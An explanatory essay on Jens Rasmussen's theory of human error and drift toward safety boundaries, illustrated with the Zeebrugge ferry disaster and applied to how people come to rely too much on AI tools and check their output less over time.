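# Jens Rasmussen's view of human error as "unsuccessful experiments in an unkind environment", applied to failures with AI tools

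## What did Rasmussen mean by an unsuccessful experiment in an unkind environment?

Jens Rasmussen (1926–2018) was a Danish engineer and safety researcher who worked for decades at Risø National Laboratory, a nuclear research centre near Roskilde. He studied how people run plants where mistakes can have serious consequences. His best-known ideas include a division of human behaviour into three levels of control and an account of human error that gives equal weight to the person and the surroundings. He argued that people constantly vary what they do at work. Most of these variations have no lasting effect, some develop into skill, and a few end in an accident because the person could not see the mistake or could not undo it in time. Rasmussen developed the account for control rooms, but it is mainly about how people learn to work with equipment they only partly understand, which includes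 AI tools.

Rasmussen came to human error from reliability engineering. According to *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, a history of his early work published by Technology's Stories, he analyzed the operator as a component of the system, with its own advantages and drawbacks, and treated the technical system as the human's environment. The phrase uses "environment" in this sense, to mean the machine, its instruments and everything else through which an action takes effect. Unlike a broken pump, which stays broken until someone repairs it, an operator who does the wrong thing often notices and corrects it. The number of recorded errors therefore depends partly on how many chances for correction the plant offers.

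### Where the phrase comes from

The idea of an "unkind" environment was in print by 1984, in *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents* (Leplat and Rasmussen, 1984). Rasmussen and Jacques Leplat, a French psychologist of work, wanted a better way to learn from accident reports, especially those from workshops and building sites. People usually correct an unsuitable action before it does damage, so the number of errors counted depends as much on how visible and reversible such actions are as on how often they occur. Leplat and Rasmussen proposed treating errors as "man-machine misfits", cases in which human variability falls outside the range that the task can accept. "Variations in performance become human errors only in an 'unkind' environment", they wrote, meaning one that does not allow immediate correction.

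A misfit is a relation between the range of what a person does and the range that the work tolerates. The same hand movement can be well within the limits on one machine and outside them on another. Leplat and Rasmussen require the analyst to determine how much people's behaviour varies and, separately, what variation the work situation accepts. This keeps the definition from being circular. If harm alone were enough to prove that the surroundings were unkind, the claim would be true of every accident and so couldn't explain any of them.

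The "experiment" half appears the same year in a Danish journal. In *Menneske-maskine samspillet i informationssamfundet* (roughly, "human-machine interplay in the information society"), Rasmussen (1984) wrote that people vary how they work from time to time, consciously and unconsciously, and that one can regard these variations as experiments in the work situation. An experiment succeeds if the person perceives it as an improvement, and it then becomes part of the routine. If it fails, the result is an "error" (his quotation marks), which someone usually corrects. In rare cases it leads to an accident, and a later investigation identifies it as an unacceptable human error.

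The full phrase, "unsuccessful experiments in an unkind environment", has not been traced to Rasmussen's own writing. The manuscript of his 1990 paper for the Royal Society, *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents*, does not contain it. Leplat and Rasmussen credit the misfit idea to a taxonomy of errors that Rasmussen wrote in 1981. Rasmussen published a taxonomy of that kind in a journal the next year, *Human errors* (1982), which is probably the best place to look for an earlier version of the wording. His 1986 book and his papers from the later 1980s are other candidates. For now, it is safest to treat the phrase as a summary of his view, not a quotation.

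### Experiments at three levels of behaviour

What counts as an experiment depends on how the person is controlling the action. Rasmussen's group worked this out partly from tape recordings of people in industrial control rooms, and Rasmussen (1983) set out the standard version of the resulting scheme in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols, and Other Distinctions*. Driving is a convenient example because Rasmussen used parts of it himself.

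Skill-based behaviour is practised routine that runs without conscious planning. A driver steers through a familiar bend this way, and often could not explain in detail how. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar cue triggers a stored rule, as when a driver moves off because the light has turned green. The rule may come from a teacher or from the driver's own experience. Knowledge-based behaviour occurs when no stored rule fits and the person has to reason from an understanding of the situation. If the brakes of a borrowed lorry feel soft, for example, the driver has to think about the load, the heat in the brakes and the hill ahead. The levels describe the person's familiarity with a task, so the same task can involve different levels for a novice and an expert.

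At the level of skill, people experiment with the balance between speed and accuracy. A driver learns the right speed for a bend from practice rather than a manual, taking it a little faster and more smoothly each week until one day the wheels drift over the line, which shows the driver where the limit is. Rasmussen makes the same point about work in general in the Danish essay, where he says that when people try to optimise what they do, occasional errors are necessary to indicate the limit of acceptable adaptation.

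When people work by rules, they experiment with cues and shortcuts. The driver, waiting at a junction, notices that the pedestrian signal turns red just before the traffic light turns green, and starts to move off when the pedestrian signal changes, which saves a second. Rasmussen found the same habit in control rooms, where operators learned to recognise the state of a plant from a few indications that the designer had not intended for that purpose, such as the noise of relays. He did not regard this as sloppiness, because nobody can demand that operators carry out a full diagnosis in every routine situation, and a large stock of rules of thumb is what distinguishes an expert.

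Knowledge-based experiments are the dangerous ones. An operator facing a fault may have several hypotheses about its cause, and working through them mentally is hard. The instruments in a traditional control room show single variables such as pressure and temperature, but the operator needs to know something broader, such as whether the boiler is ready to start. That means combining many readings mentally, perhaps under severe stress. Rasmussen wrote that it is natural to test the hypotheses by manipulating the plant itself. But if the hypothesis is wrong, the action can bring the plant into a state that nobody can control. He added that in this situation it may be difficult to tell human "errors" from entirely natural and necessary reactions. The lorry driver with the soft brakes is in the same position. Pressing the pedal hard is the quickest way to find out what is wrong, but whether it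 is reasonable depends on where the lorry is.

One of Leplat and Rasmussen's own cases comes close to this. A driver's usual lorry had broken down, and the replacement was unfamiliar, had faulty brakes and was overloaded. The usual road was closed for repairs, and the detour turned out to have a steep slope. The driver lost control in a curve, hit a wall and was severely injured. Leplat and Rasmussen use the case to show how to draw an accident as a tree of variations from normal work, but it also illustrates the unkind environment. On a flat road, the driver might have discovered the weak brakes through one alarmingly long stop and gone slowly afterwards, but on the slope the driver discovered them in the accident itself.

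### Two errors that adaptation produces

People who learn by trial can go wrong in two ways. They may try a new pairing of cue and action that does not work, or they may act on a cue that has worked for years but is no longer valid because conditions have changed.

The driver at the junction can make both errors. If the driver tries the shortcut for the first time at another junction, where the pedestrian signal turns red to let the cross traffic through, that is a failed trial. Now suppose that the shortcut works several hundred times at the usual junction, and then the city changes the order of the lights. The driver moves off as always, into the path of a bus. The driver was not experimenting that morning in any ordinary sense, but was relying on the result of an experiment that had succeeded long ago and was now out of date.

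Rasmussen described the outdated cue as a trap. The mental shortcut is efficient in normal situations, but a fault may change the state of the plant without changing the few signs the operator has learned to watch. He compared these signs to traffic lights, which direct an experienced driver who no longer assesses the traffic in the junction. The trap is more dangerous than the failed trial because experience doesn't protect against it. Each success makes the person more confident in the cue without testing it under the conditions in which it fails. In his 1983 paper, Rasmussen wrote more generally that goal-directed behaviour does not necessarily depend on feedback during its course, but on "the experience from previous attempts". If those attempts all took place under normal conditions, someone can carry out the action perfectly and still be wrong when conditions change.

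Bad shortcuts also survive their trials because an experiment "succeeds" when the person perceives an improvement, and some things are much easier to perceive than others. Rasmussen distinguished process criteria, such as time, effort and strain, which a worker feels immediately, from product criteria, such as correctness and safety, which the work must achieve. Whether the work meets the product criteria often becomes clear only later. The Danish essay gives the examples of starting up a plant and baking a cake, where the goal does not directly control behaviour because the person reaches it only after a long chain of actions. A cook who skips a step saves five minutes immediately but doesn't find out how the cake turned out until an hour later.

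The delay can be much longer for effects on safety. A changed routine may do no harm until it coincides with a technical fault, and Rasmussen thought this happened in many cases. Until then, the worker can see only that the shortcut is faster and less tiring, and that nothing has gone wrong. When a whole workplace learns this way, normal practice can migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which a way of working can lead to an accident, without anyone having decided to take a risk.

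### Why Rasmussen did not want to remove error

By 1990 Rasmussen held that errors in changing work cannot be removed, "nor should they be". It is fairly easy to accept that they cannot be removed. Rasmussen had two arguments for the less obvious claim that they should not be.

The variation that produces errors also produces competence. A workforce that never departed from its instructions would make fewer failed trials, but it would also never develop the manual skill and know-how that keep a plant running when the instructions do not fit. Safety researchers still make this case. In *The ironies of human factors*, Erik Hollnagel and Dekker (2025) complain that their field tends to treat variability as a liability to be eliminated or controlled. They call it an indispensable asset and say that few of the field's usual remedies, such as training, procedures and automation, would work without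 it.

Rasmussen's other argument is that people learn where the limit is by making errors, so if a designer moves the limit, people will move too. He cited traffic research in which improvements to dangerous stretches of road led to higher speeds and a different mix of accidents, but not to fewer accidents. He also noted that radar had reduced collisions between ships by less than expected, and that ships with radar went faster in fog. He gave no figures for either example, and two examples cannot establish how common the effect is. They do show that people can use up a safety margin by going faster, which is a problem for anyone who plans to eliminate errors through design.

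Rasmussen also doubted that errors could usefully be collected as a distinct category of behaviour. In *The Role of Error in Organizing Behaviour*, Rasmussen (1989) concluded that the definition of error is ambiguous and depends on the purpose of the analysis, including where an investigator stops looking for earlier causes. In *The concept of human error*, Rasmussen (1999) noted that accident analyses often name human error as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases, but that large programmes to classify fragments of behaviour as errors had achieved no significant success. The misfit definition suggests that this is because the same fragment can be an error in one setting and harmless in another, so a catalogue of fragments leaves out the settings that help make them errors.

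In the Danish essay, Rasmussen says designers should shape the conditions of work so that the person, or someone else in the system, can observe an error and correct its effect in time, rather than aim for the absence of error. An environment is therefore unkind if it makes errors either hard to notice or hard to reverse. The lorry driver on the slope could observe the problem but had no way to reverse it, while a clerk who types a wrong figure into a spreadsheet can reverse it with one keystroke for as long as the file exists, but may never notice it. Rasmussen, Pedersen and colleagues (1981), in *Classification system for reporting events involving human malfunctions*, had already applied this idea to a reporting scheme for nuclear plants. The scheme had one category for the potential for self-correction and another for how the plant's staff detected the event, from which an analyst could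 estimate how long an unsuitable act had gone unseen.

Rasmussen also warned that a tool that supports people well in doing a job does not necessarily help them discover their mistakes well, because the information they use to coordinate their actions is different from the information they use to check the effects. He was writing about computer screens in control rooms, which he expected to put more and more people in indirect contact with their work.

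The last condition for reliability concerns motives. Process criteria, such as effort, must not override product criteria, such as quality. A visible and reversible error will still go uncorrected if looking for it takes effort every time and turns something up once a year. The worker feels the effort immediately but rarely sees the benefit. Either the safe way of working has to be reasonably easy, or the work has to give people some sense of the product's quality while they can still change it.

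### Are slips of attention experiments?

A driver setting out for the supermarket on a Saturday absent-mindedly takes the road to the office. Another accidentally presses the wrong pedal. Calling either of these an experiment seems strained. Neither driver had a hypothesis or was looking for a better way of doing anything, and neither would have kept the new method if it had worked.

Rasmussen recognized the difference early. According to the 1981 report, a meaningful count of errors must separate intrinsic variability and spontaneous errors from psychologically normal reactions to events or to changes in the work. The mechanisms it lists include forgetting an isolated act, mistaking one alternative for another, and variability of movement. By about 1990, Rasmussen had distinguished four sources of error: adaptation, conflicts between levels of control, limited resources, and random variability.

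Only adaptation consists of experiments in the full sense. The Saturday driver's error came from a conflict between levels of control, in which a strong routine took over from a weaker intention. The 1981 report calls this "stereotype take-over". It is a by-product of earlier experiments that went well, since people slip only into routines they have already learned, but it is not itself an experiment. Limited resources explain why someone with too much to keep in mind fails to consider a side effect. The foot on the wrong pedal may be just random variability.

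The objection is right about the word "experiment", which fits one of the four sources well and two of the others partly at best. A defender of the phrase could reply that Rasmussen's experiments do not have to be deliberate, since he said that the variations may be unconscious. Some random variability would then count, because people presumably improve at a manual skill by keeping the small random variations that work. This reply does little to explain how forgetting a step in a procedure could be an experiment, since the omission is clearly not a possible improvement.

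The "unkind environment" part of Rasmussen's phrase still holds, because an error from any of the four sources becomes an accident only if no one corrects it in time. The 1984 definition of error as a misfit also covers variability in general, whether or not anyone is experimenting. Distinguishing the sources still matters for predicting errors. Rasmussen and colleagues observed that for some spontaneous slips, the number of opportunities for error depends only on how often people perform the task, so an error rate makes sense. For errors with outside causes, the relation is more complicated, and a rate measured in one plant applies only to very similar work.

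## How does sensible adaptation lead to accidents?

Sensible adaptation leads to accidents when many people each save a little money or effort and none of them can see how much of the safety margin the others have already used up. Rasmussen came to this view gradually, as his research moved from control room operators to the people who plan their work, and eventually to managers, regulators and legislators. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) presents this view in a diagram that safety researchers still use.

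### A space with three boundaries

A job fixes what people must achieve but leaves them many choices about how to do it. A maintenance crew that has to inspect a pump by Friday, for example, can still choose who goes, what to check first and how long to spend. Each set of choices is one way of working, or one point in what Rasmussen calls a space of possibilities.

Three boundaries enclose the space. Work that crosses the boundary of economic failure costs more than the organisation can afford. Work that crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload takes more effort than people can or will give. When work crosses the boundary of acceptable performance, people can lose control of the process and have an accident.

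The diagram is a large rounded shape. Its upper right edge is labelled "economic failure", its lower right edge "unacceptable workload" and its whole left edge "acceptable performance". An arrow points inward, roughly left, from each of the two right-hand edges. The upper arrow is management's pressure toward efficiency, and the lower one is the workers' preference for less effort. A small zigzag in the middle represents people's experiments. A dashed line a little way inside the left edge shows the boundary as people perceive it, and the gap between the line and the edge is the error margin. An arrow pointing right from the left edge represents safety campaigns.

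Rasmussen compared the zigzag to Brownian movement, the jitter of molecules in a gas. People adjust their methods as local conditions change from day to day, and these adjustments have no overall direction of their own. The two arrows, which he called gradients, show what gives them one. Workers discover by trying things out which methods take less effort, and managers usually make it clear which cost less. Both lessons lead people away from the right-hand edges and toward the left one. Rasmussen thought that work would very likely migrate systematically toward the boundary of acceptable performance, and that an accident could happen if someone crossed it and could not get back.

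Even a weak gradient can shift a crew's working practice a long way if it lasts. Suppose chance moves the practice one step left or right each week, and the wish to save effort adds a tenth of a step to the left. The chance steps partly cancel out, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of weeks, while the small leftward steps add up in full. After 25 weeks, the typical random movement is 5 steps and the drift is 2.5, which an observer could easily miss. After 400 weeks, the random movement is typically 20 steps and the drift is 40. These numbers are invented, since Rasmussen gave no equations and his diagram has no units, but they show why practice can seem only to vary for months while it is also drifting in one direction.

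According to Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), Rasmussen's diagram shows the space in which people choose how to work and should not be read as an engineer's plot of a system's state, such as its temperature and pressure, though it looks like one. Rasmussen later used the model more loosely. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applied it to patient safety and gave a whole organisation a single "operating point" that moves continuously. A single point is convenient for discussion but harder to measure, because the choices of several hundred hospital staff have no single position that anyone can observe.

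### The Zeebrugge ferry

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen drew the causes as a tree with two main branches, one for the ship's impaired stability and one for how the crew handled docking. The decisions behind these causes came from six areas: vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, traffic scheduling and the operation of the ship.

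On the stability branch, the shipyard had added equipment, which made the ship heavier, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and passenger management let too many people aboard. On the docking branch, operations management had transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the berth and docking procedure differed from those at Calais. It also issued the standing orders and applied time pressure. The captain's planning and the crew's working patterns had adapted to these conditions, and the crew ended up with what Rasmussen called unsafe heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that no longer protected the ship.

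Rasmussen did not give each person's reasons beyond saying that all of them were trying to optimise cost-effectiveness locally, but ordinary reasons are easy to imagine. A shipyard that fits extra equipment is doing what its customer ordered, and the equipment weighs little compared with the ship. A haulier who overloads a lorry saves money and has seen many such lorries cross safely. Staff who let extra passengers board avoid leaving customers on the quay. A scheduler who moves a ship to another route fills a gap in the timetable. A manager who presses for punctual departures is doing what ferry passengers want, and a crew with little time divides the work so that nobody has to wait.

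Nobody in this account chose to send out an overloaded ship with its doors open. Someone would have needed information from all six areas at once to see that this could happen, and Rasmussen thought people making daily decisions in separate departments would very probably not have it. An investigator can assemble the tree quickly because they already know from the accident which of the thousands of decisions belong in it.

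Rasmussen went further and argued that once an organisation is in this state, preventing one "root cause" would very likely only delay the accident until another cause released it. One ferry accident is not enough to confirm this, and the claim is more convincing for some remedies than for others. Replacing one tired crew member would have left everything else in place, but a lamp on the bridge that showed whether the doors were open would have helped no matter who or what had left them open.

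The people responsible for holding the boundary were under pressure too. Rasmussen used supertanker and ferry accidents to map the conflicts in shipping during the depressed market of the 1980s. He wrote that competition had neutralised insurers and national administrations, and that shipowners influenced the classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships. The societies cooperated with the owners and did not inform legislators adequately.

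### Why layers of protection can hide the danger

Designers of hazardous plants usually rely on several independent protections, known as defence in depth, so that no single fault can cause a disaster. Rasmussen accepted this logic but saw a serious weakness in it, which is that nothing visible happens when one layer fails and the others hold. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he observed that people survive driving through Paris in the rush hour because their slips have immediate effects that they can correct. Someone who disables one of three protections in a chemical plant sees no such effect.

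A plant might have an alarm, a relief valve and a standby pump. An operator silences the alarm because it keeps going off for no reason. A technician postpones the valve test to avoid stopping production, and a manager delays repairs to the standby pump because the main pump runs well. Nothing goes wrong that week, so each of them concludes that the decision was fine. Each decision might have been fine if the other two protections had been working. How far each person can safely go depends on what the others have done, but they work in different departments and may not know.

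Faults are much more likely to coincide when they stay hidden for longer. Suppose that each of three independent layers fails once every 100 days on average and is repaired after one day. Each layer is then out of action about 1% of the time, and all three are out together about one-millionth of the time. If each fault instead goes unnoticed for 20 days, each layer is out about 20% of the time, and all three are out together about 0.8% of the time. This dangerous coincidence is now 8,000 times as likely, even though faults are no more frequent. Rasmussen therefore expected more benefit from finding hidden errors sooner than from making them rarer.

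Even this calculation understates the risk, because it assumes the layers fail independently. If one round of budget cuts delays the valve test, the pump repair and the alarm replacement, the valve, pump and alarm will tend to fail together. Rasmussen expected defences to degenerate systematically wherever pressure to be cost-effective dominated.

Rasmussen argued that smooth production was necessary for safety but not sufficient. He was replying to an industry body that had claimed in 1986 that a nuclear plant's high availability was an indirect indicator of its safety, since poor availability usually goes with defective equipment or operations. He also noted that separate safety departments have no visible results when they succeed, so they are among the first to suffer when money is short.

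### Wider margins or visible limits

Keeping normal work further from the boundary may not prevent accidents, because people may use the extra margin to improve performance, as crews did on ships with radar. Rasmussen cited similar findings for anti-lock car brakes and separate bicycle paths. One explanation, which the psychologist Gerald Wilde called risk homeostasis, is that people adapt until the risk they perceive returns to its usual level. Rasmussen thought people respond to how much in control they feel rather than to an abstract quantity such as risk. His explanation gives designers more options, because they can change what a driver or operator feels near the limit.

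A wider margin can even increase the danger. Safety depends on how much room people have to recover once they begin to lose control, and an improvement may shrink that room or make the loss of control more abrupt. For a driver who uses all the available grip, a car that holds the road perfectly up to a high speed and then slides without warning is more dangerous than one that starts to slip gently at a lower speed.

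Rasmussen thought a safety campaign could push practice back from the boundary of safe operation only for as long as the campaign continued, because the pressure to save cost and effort never stops. He preferred to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people doing the work, and give them opportunities to learn to cope near it. He thought this could also save money, since working close to a known limit may be safer than insisting on a large margin that erodes unpredictably.

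A kind environment protects people by absorbing their mistakes, but it can also remove the evidence that a mistake occurred. An environment that makes the limit obvious may allow no second chance, like a cliff edge. The rumble strip at the side of a motorway is a good compromise, because a driver who drifts onto it gets a loud, harmless warning and still has time to steer back. The equivalent in a plant with layers of protection would be a safeguard that works without the public noticing but alerts staff each time it has caught something or stopped working. Rasmussen suggested decision support systems that would alert managers when someone had violated a precondition for safety, along with an index of the current level of safety.

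### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

In 2022, modellers turned Rasmussen's account into a system dynamics simulation, a computer model in which quantities build up over time and feed back on one another. The simulated organisation was under pressure to improve its performance. In a variety of scenarios, it behaved as Rasmussen had described. The boundary it treated as acceptable shifted, and it came to operate with very little margin and a very high risk of catastrophic failure. This boundary corresponds to the dashed line in the 1997 diagram. If people cross the line and nothing happens, they may conclude that it was too cautious, much as users of an AI tool may check its answers less after a run of good ones.

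The simulation shows that Rasmussen's account is coherent, because the forces he named are enough to produce drift without anyone being reckless. This is a useful check on an argument that had existed mainly as prose and a drawing, and the simulation can also help to compare possible remedies. But the modellers built those forces in, so the result cannot show whether the forces operate in real organisations, how strong they are, or how often something else cancels them out.

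Rasmussen's real-world evidence for systematic migration came from court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Courts do not write reports on companies that cut the same corners for thirty years without an accident, or that noticed the problem and stopped. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether drift usually leads to disaster or whether almost every organisation shows signs of it. Rasmussen partly recognised this difficulty, writing that unacceptable violations are easy to identify "after the fact" even though each may have been reasonable, or necessary for the work, at the time.

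Ordinary safety statistics are of limited help in anticipating accidents. Dekker and Pitzer's (2015) research review, *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, noted that large fatal accidents sometimes surprise industries that measure safety by the absence of incidents and injuries. *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal*, an article on safety management systems, treats it as long accepted that measures based mainly on bad outcomes cannot capture how safe a changing system is, and describes finding good advance indicators as still a challenge.

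Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, explains why growing risk is hard to detect in software, even though computers record so much of what happens. Many of the useful signals are shares of a whole, such as how a team divides its effort, and standard methods for detecting anomalies can confuse a harmless trade-off with a growing risk. Suppose a team spends 60% of its time on new features, 30% on repairs and 10% on testing. An ordinary distance measure gives the same result for moving five percentage points from features to repairs as for moving five from testing to repairs, but the second change halves the time spent on testing. Software also changes so quickly that a monitoring scheme may be out of date before the rare failure that would have tested it occurs.

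The best reply to the objection is that people often do see warning signs in advance. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, a paper on drift in healthcare, lists problems that staff report before anything goes badly wrong, such as near misses, inadequate staffing, failing equipment and omitted safety procedures. If no harm follows, the organisation gets used to them. The paper proposes listening to patients as well, which makes sense in Rasmussen's terms because a patient passes through several departments and may notice combinations of problems that no single department sees. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, likewise argued that precursors are visible only in hindsight when an organisation has no effective system for learning from incidents. On this view, poor record-keeping is part of the reason people recognise the signs only afterwards. This reply still needs evidence that such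 reports are more common where accidents later happen than where they do not.

Field studies confirm one part of the model, that people adapt, without relying on evidence from accidents. Rasmussen cited research by Fujita and by Vicente and colleagues which found that nuclear operators modify their instructions during normal work, even though theirs is one of the most tightly controlled jobs. These findings do not show that the operators are moving toward a boundary. To show that, a researcher would need to locate the boundary in advance and observe the work repeatedly.

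In some plants, a formal risk analysis states the assumptions under which the plant is safe, such as how often staff will test a valve. Rasmussen wanted operators to treat those assumptions as specifications and monitor them throughout the plant's life. An inspector could then compare the number of overdue tests from year to year and detect drift without waiting for an accident, at least for hazards the analyst had anticipated. Rasmussen conceded in 1997 that making the boundaries of safe operation explicit for less structured work still needed research.

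## Why do careful people come to rely too much on AI?

Checking an AI tool's work takes time every day and turns up a mistake only now and then, so a careful person who skips a check usually finds that nothing goes wrong. On Rasmussen's account, this is how overreliance would begin. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output or action when checking or refusing it would have been right. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used the word "misuse" for relying on automation when one should not, without implying bad intent. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a review of later research, describes overreliance as typically unintentional. Some of the causes it lists lie outside the user, such as interfaces that never give anyone a reason to pause and organisations that treat an AI system as an authority.

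### Rasmussen in research on AI

Researchers who apply Rasmussen's ideas to AI mostly use his later work on organisations. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) borrow his 1997 model of risk management, which has layers from front-line staff up to government. They place human oversight of AI within these layers, as one safeguard that cannot address every risk. In their example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects single reports, a developer watches for declining accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer can order retraining. They say that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. This is close to Rasmussen's own requirement that people can observe an error and correct its effect in time.

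Others apply the migration model to the AI system itself. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes time-limited certificates for high-risk AI and cites Rasmussen for the idea that systems move beyond their safe operating limits. The proposal mainly concerns changes in the model's performance, whereas Rasmussen was describing changes in how people work. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) includes his three levels of behaviour as one of two models of how operators control their actions in changing situations. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues used work domain analysis, a method that grew out of Rasmussen's research, to look for risks in an imagined combat aircraft run by a very advanced AI. One of their five categories was enfeeblement, the loss of human abilities through dependence on the machine.

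Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. The paper builds on Dekker and on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied how NASA came to accept damaged seals before the *Challenger* disaster. It argues that companies that build AI are drifting in the same way, partly through "false assurance from prior success", which means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Individual users can make the same bad inference.

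None of these works goes so far as to describe a user's overreliance as one of Rasmussen's experiments. Most of the evidence for that idea has to come from studies that were not designed to test his theory.

### How checking becomes a habit

An analyst might use an AI tool to summarise supplier contracts. At first the analyst reads each contract alongside its summary and thinks about what the clauses mean, which is knowledge-based behaviour. One busy Friday, a few weeks later, the analyst sends on a summary without reading the contract, and nothing bad happens. In Rasmussen's terms, the experiment has succeeded because the analyst has felt an improvement.

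After a few dozen successes, the analyst adopts the rule that a summary is good enough to send if it reads smoothly and has the usual headings. Because such summaries have worked before, the analyst now checks only for these cues. Later, glancing at the summary and clicking send becomes a practised routine that takes no thought.

Then the company starts buying from abroad under contracts governed by another country's law, or the provider replaces the model overnight. The analyst keeps sending the summaries on because they read as smoothly as before, even though smooth writing is no longer a reliable sign that they are accurate.

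Suppose the analyst receives 50 summaries a week and needs six minutes to check each one. The tool gets one summary in 200 wrong, and one wrong summary in ten causes harm that the analyst can see, such as a missed deadline. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to many kinds of work. Skipping the checks saves five hours a week. A wrong summary goes out about every four weeks, but visible harm occurs only about every 40 weeks, after the analyst has saved 200 hours. The table compares this tool with one that is five times as reliable.

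| | 1 in 200 wrong | 1 in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between wrong summaries | 4 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Average time between visible harms | 40 weeks | 200 weeks |
| Hours saved per visible harm | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a year without visible harm | 27% | 77% |

The better tool does less damage, but the analyst also learns less about its limits from using it. About three in four users would go a whole year without seeing any harm, and they could naturally conclude that checking is a waste of time.

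Careful people who skip checks might be right to do so. If each visible harm creates less than 200 hours of work and the silent errors do no harm, skipping every check is sensible even with the worse tool. If one of the silent errors is in a liability clause and comes to light in five years, skipping may be a terrible choice. The analyst notices the saved hours every Friday but has almost no information about the clause, so the habit of skipping checks will form in either case.

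In a working paper discussed on a Tuck School of Business podcast, Alva Taylor, Rob Shumsky and James Siderius argue that AI most endangers skill when it is generally reliable but inconsistent. That makes sense, since users stay alert when a tool fails every day and have no need to if it never fails.

### Do people check less as they gain experience?

People describe the first steps of this sequence in *Looks Fine to Me*, for which Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, a mix of students and professionals. One had examined the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked only whether the program ran, or read the details only when something had gone wrong. Some knew they were doing this, and others realised only later. The interviews show that the pattern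 exists, but 12 people's recollections of their own habits can't establish how common it is.

Usage data cover far more people. Anthropic, an AI company, measured how much freedom users give its coding agent, Claude Code, which can write, run and change software by itself. According to The Decoder, new users let it act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share is more than 40%. Rasmussen's account predicts this rise, but there are other explanations. Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that the default settings require approval of every action, so part of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to suit them. The comparison is also between sessions at different levels of experience, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting than average from the start.

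Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They approve fewer actions in advance but step in more while the agent is working, which could be a better way to supervise. The higher interruption rate could also mean that experienced users set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Neither number measures whether people caught the actions that mattered.

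The same problem affects a figure that Anthropic published in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and says that manual review "can become habitual". But if only one action in 200 were unsafe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. A high approval rate therefore does not show whether users check carefully or not at all. Only the share of unsafe actions that they refused could show that. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product that makes the agent ask for approval less often.

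Even a good measure of how often people check AI output would need to be repeated. Krasnovsky demonstrates this with software that retries failed requests. In both of two test runs, retries made up 16.67% of attempts, well under a limit of 50%, but the share had just fallen to that level in one run and just risen to it in the other. Similarly, a manager who measured a team's rate of checking only once could miss that it was falling.

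Tiredness could produce a similar decline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the decline to decision fatigue, in which repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny "until review becomes reflexive". Scrutiny should recover after a weekend if reviewers are tired, but not if they have learned that checking isn't worth the effort. Approval rates by hour and day of the week would help distinguish the two causes.

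### When nothing signals the mistake

The evidence is better for the later step, in which the cue fails and the user doesn't notice. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, had a defect that the automatic checks missed, or had a defect that they caught. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked and how confident they felt.

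Participants readily identified the faulty code when a visible failure pointed to it, but they often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many did check the code when there was no visible failure, but they used generic checks that could not reveal the defect, and some found evidence of the defect and misread it. Every participant worked under all three conditions, so differences between careful and careless people cannot explain the contrast. The study is therefore good evidence that the surroundings matter. It covered a set of tasks rather than months of work, so it cannot show how habits form.

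Errors in an AI tool's advice can also mislead experts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could use or ignore a language model's advice. One group received advice without errors, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The group with error-free advice scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored about 73%.

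The flawed advice was assigned at random, so the errors very probably caused the difference. But the trial was short, and half of the cases in one of the two groups came with bad advice, a far higher error rate than most people would tolerate in a tool they use every day. The trial shows that a plausible error can mislead a trained person who is new to the tool. The contract analyst's problem is different because it comes from a long run of good answers.

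### Losing the skill to check

People who practise a skill less may become worse at noticing when the tool is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to examinations that doctors still performed without AI at four Polish centres after the centres introduced an AI detection aid at the end of 2021.

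The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, in The ASCO Post, reports that they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations afterwards. The rate fell at every centre, but by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the patient's age and sex, exposure to AI was associated with about 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma.

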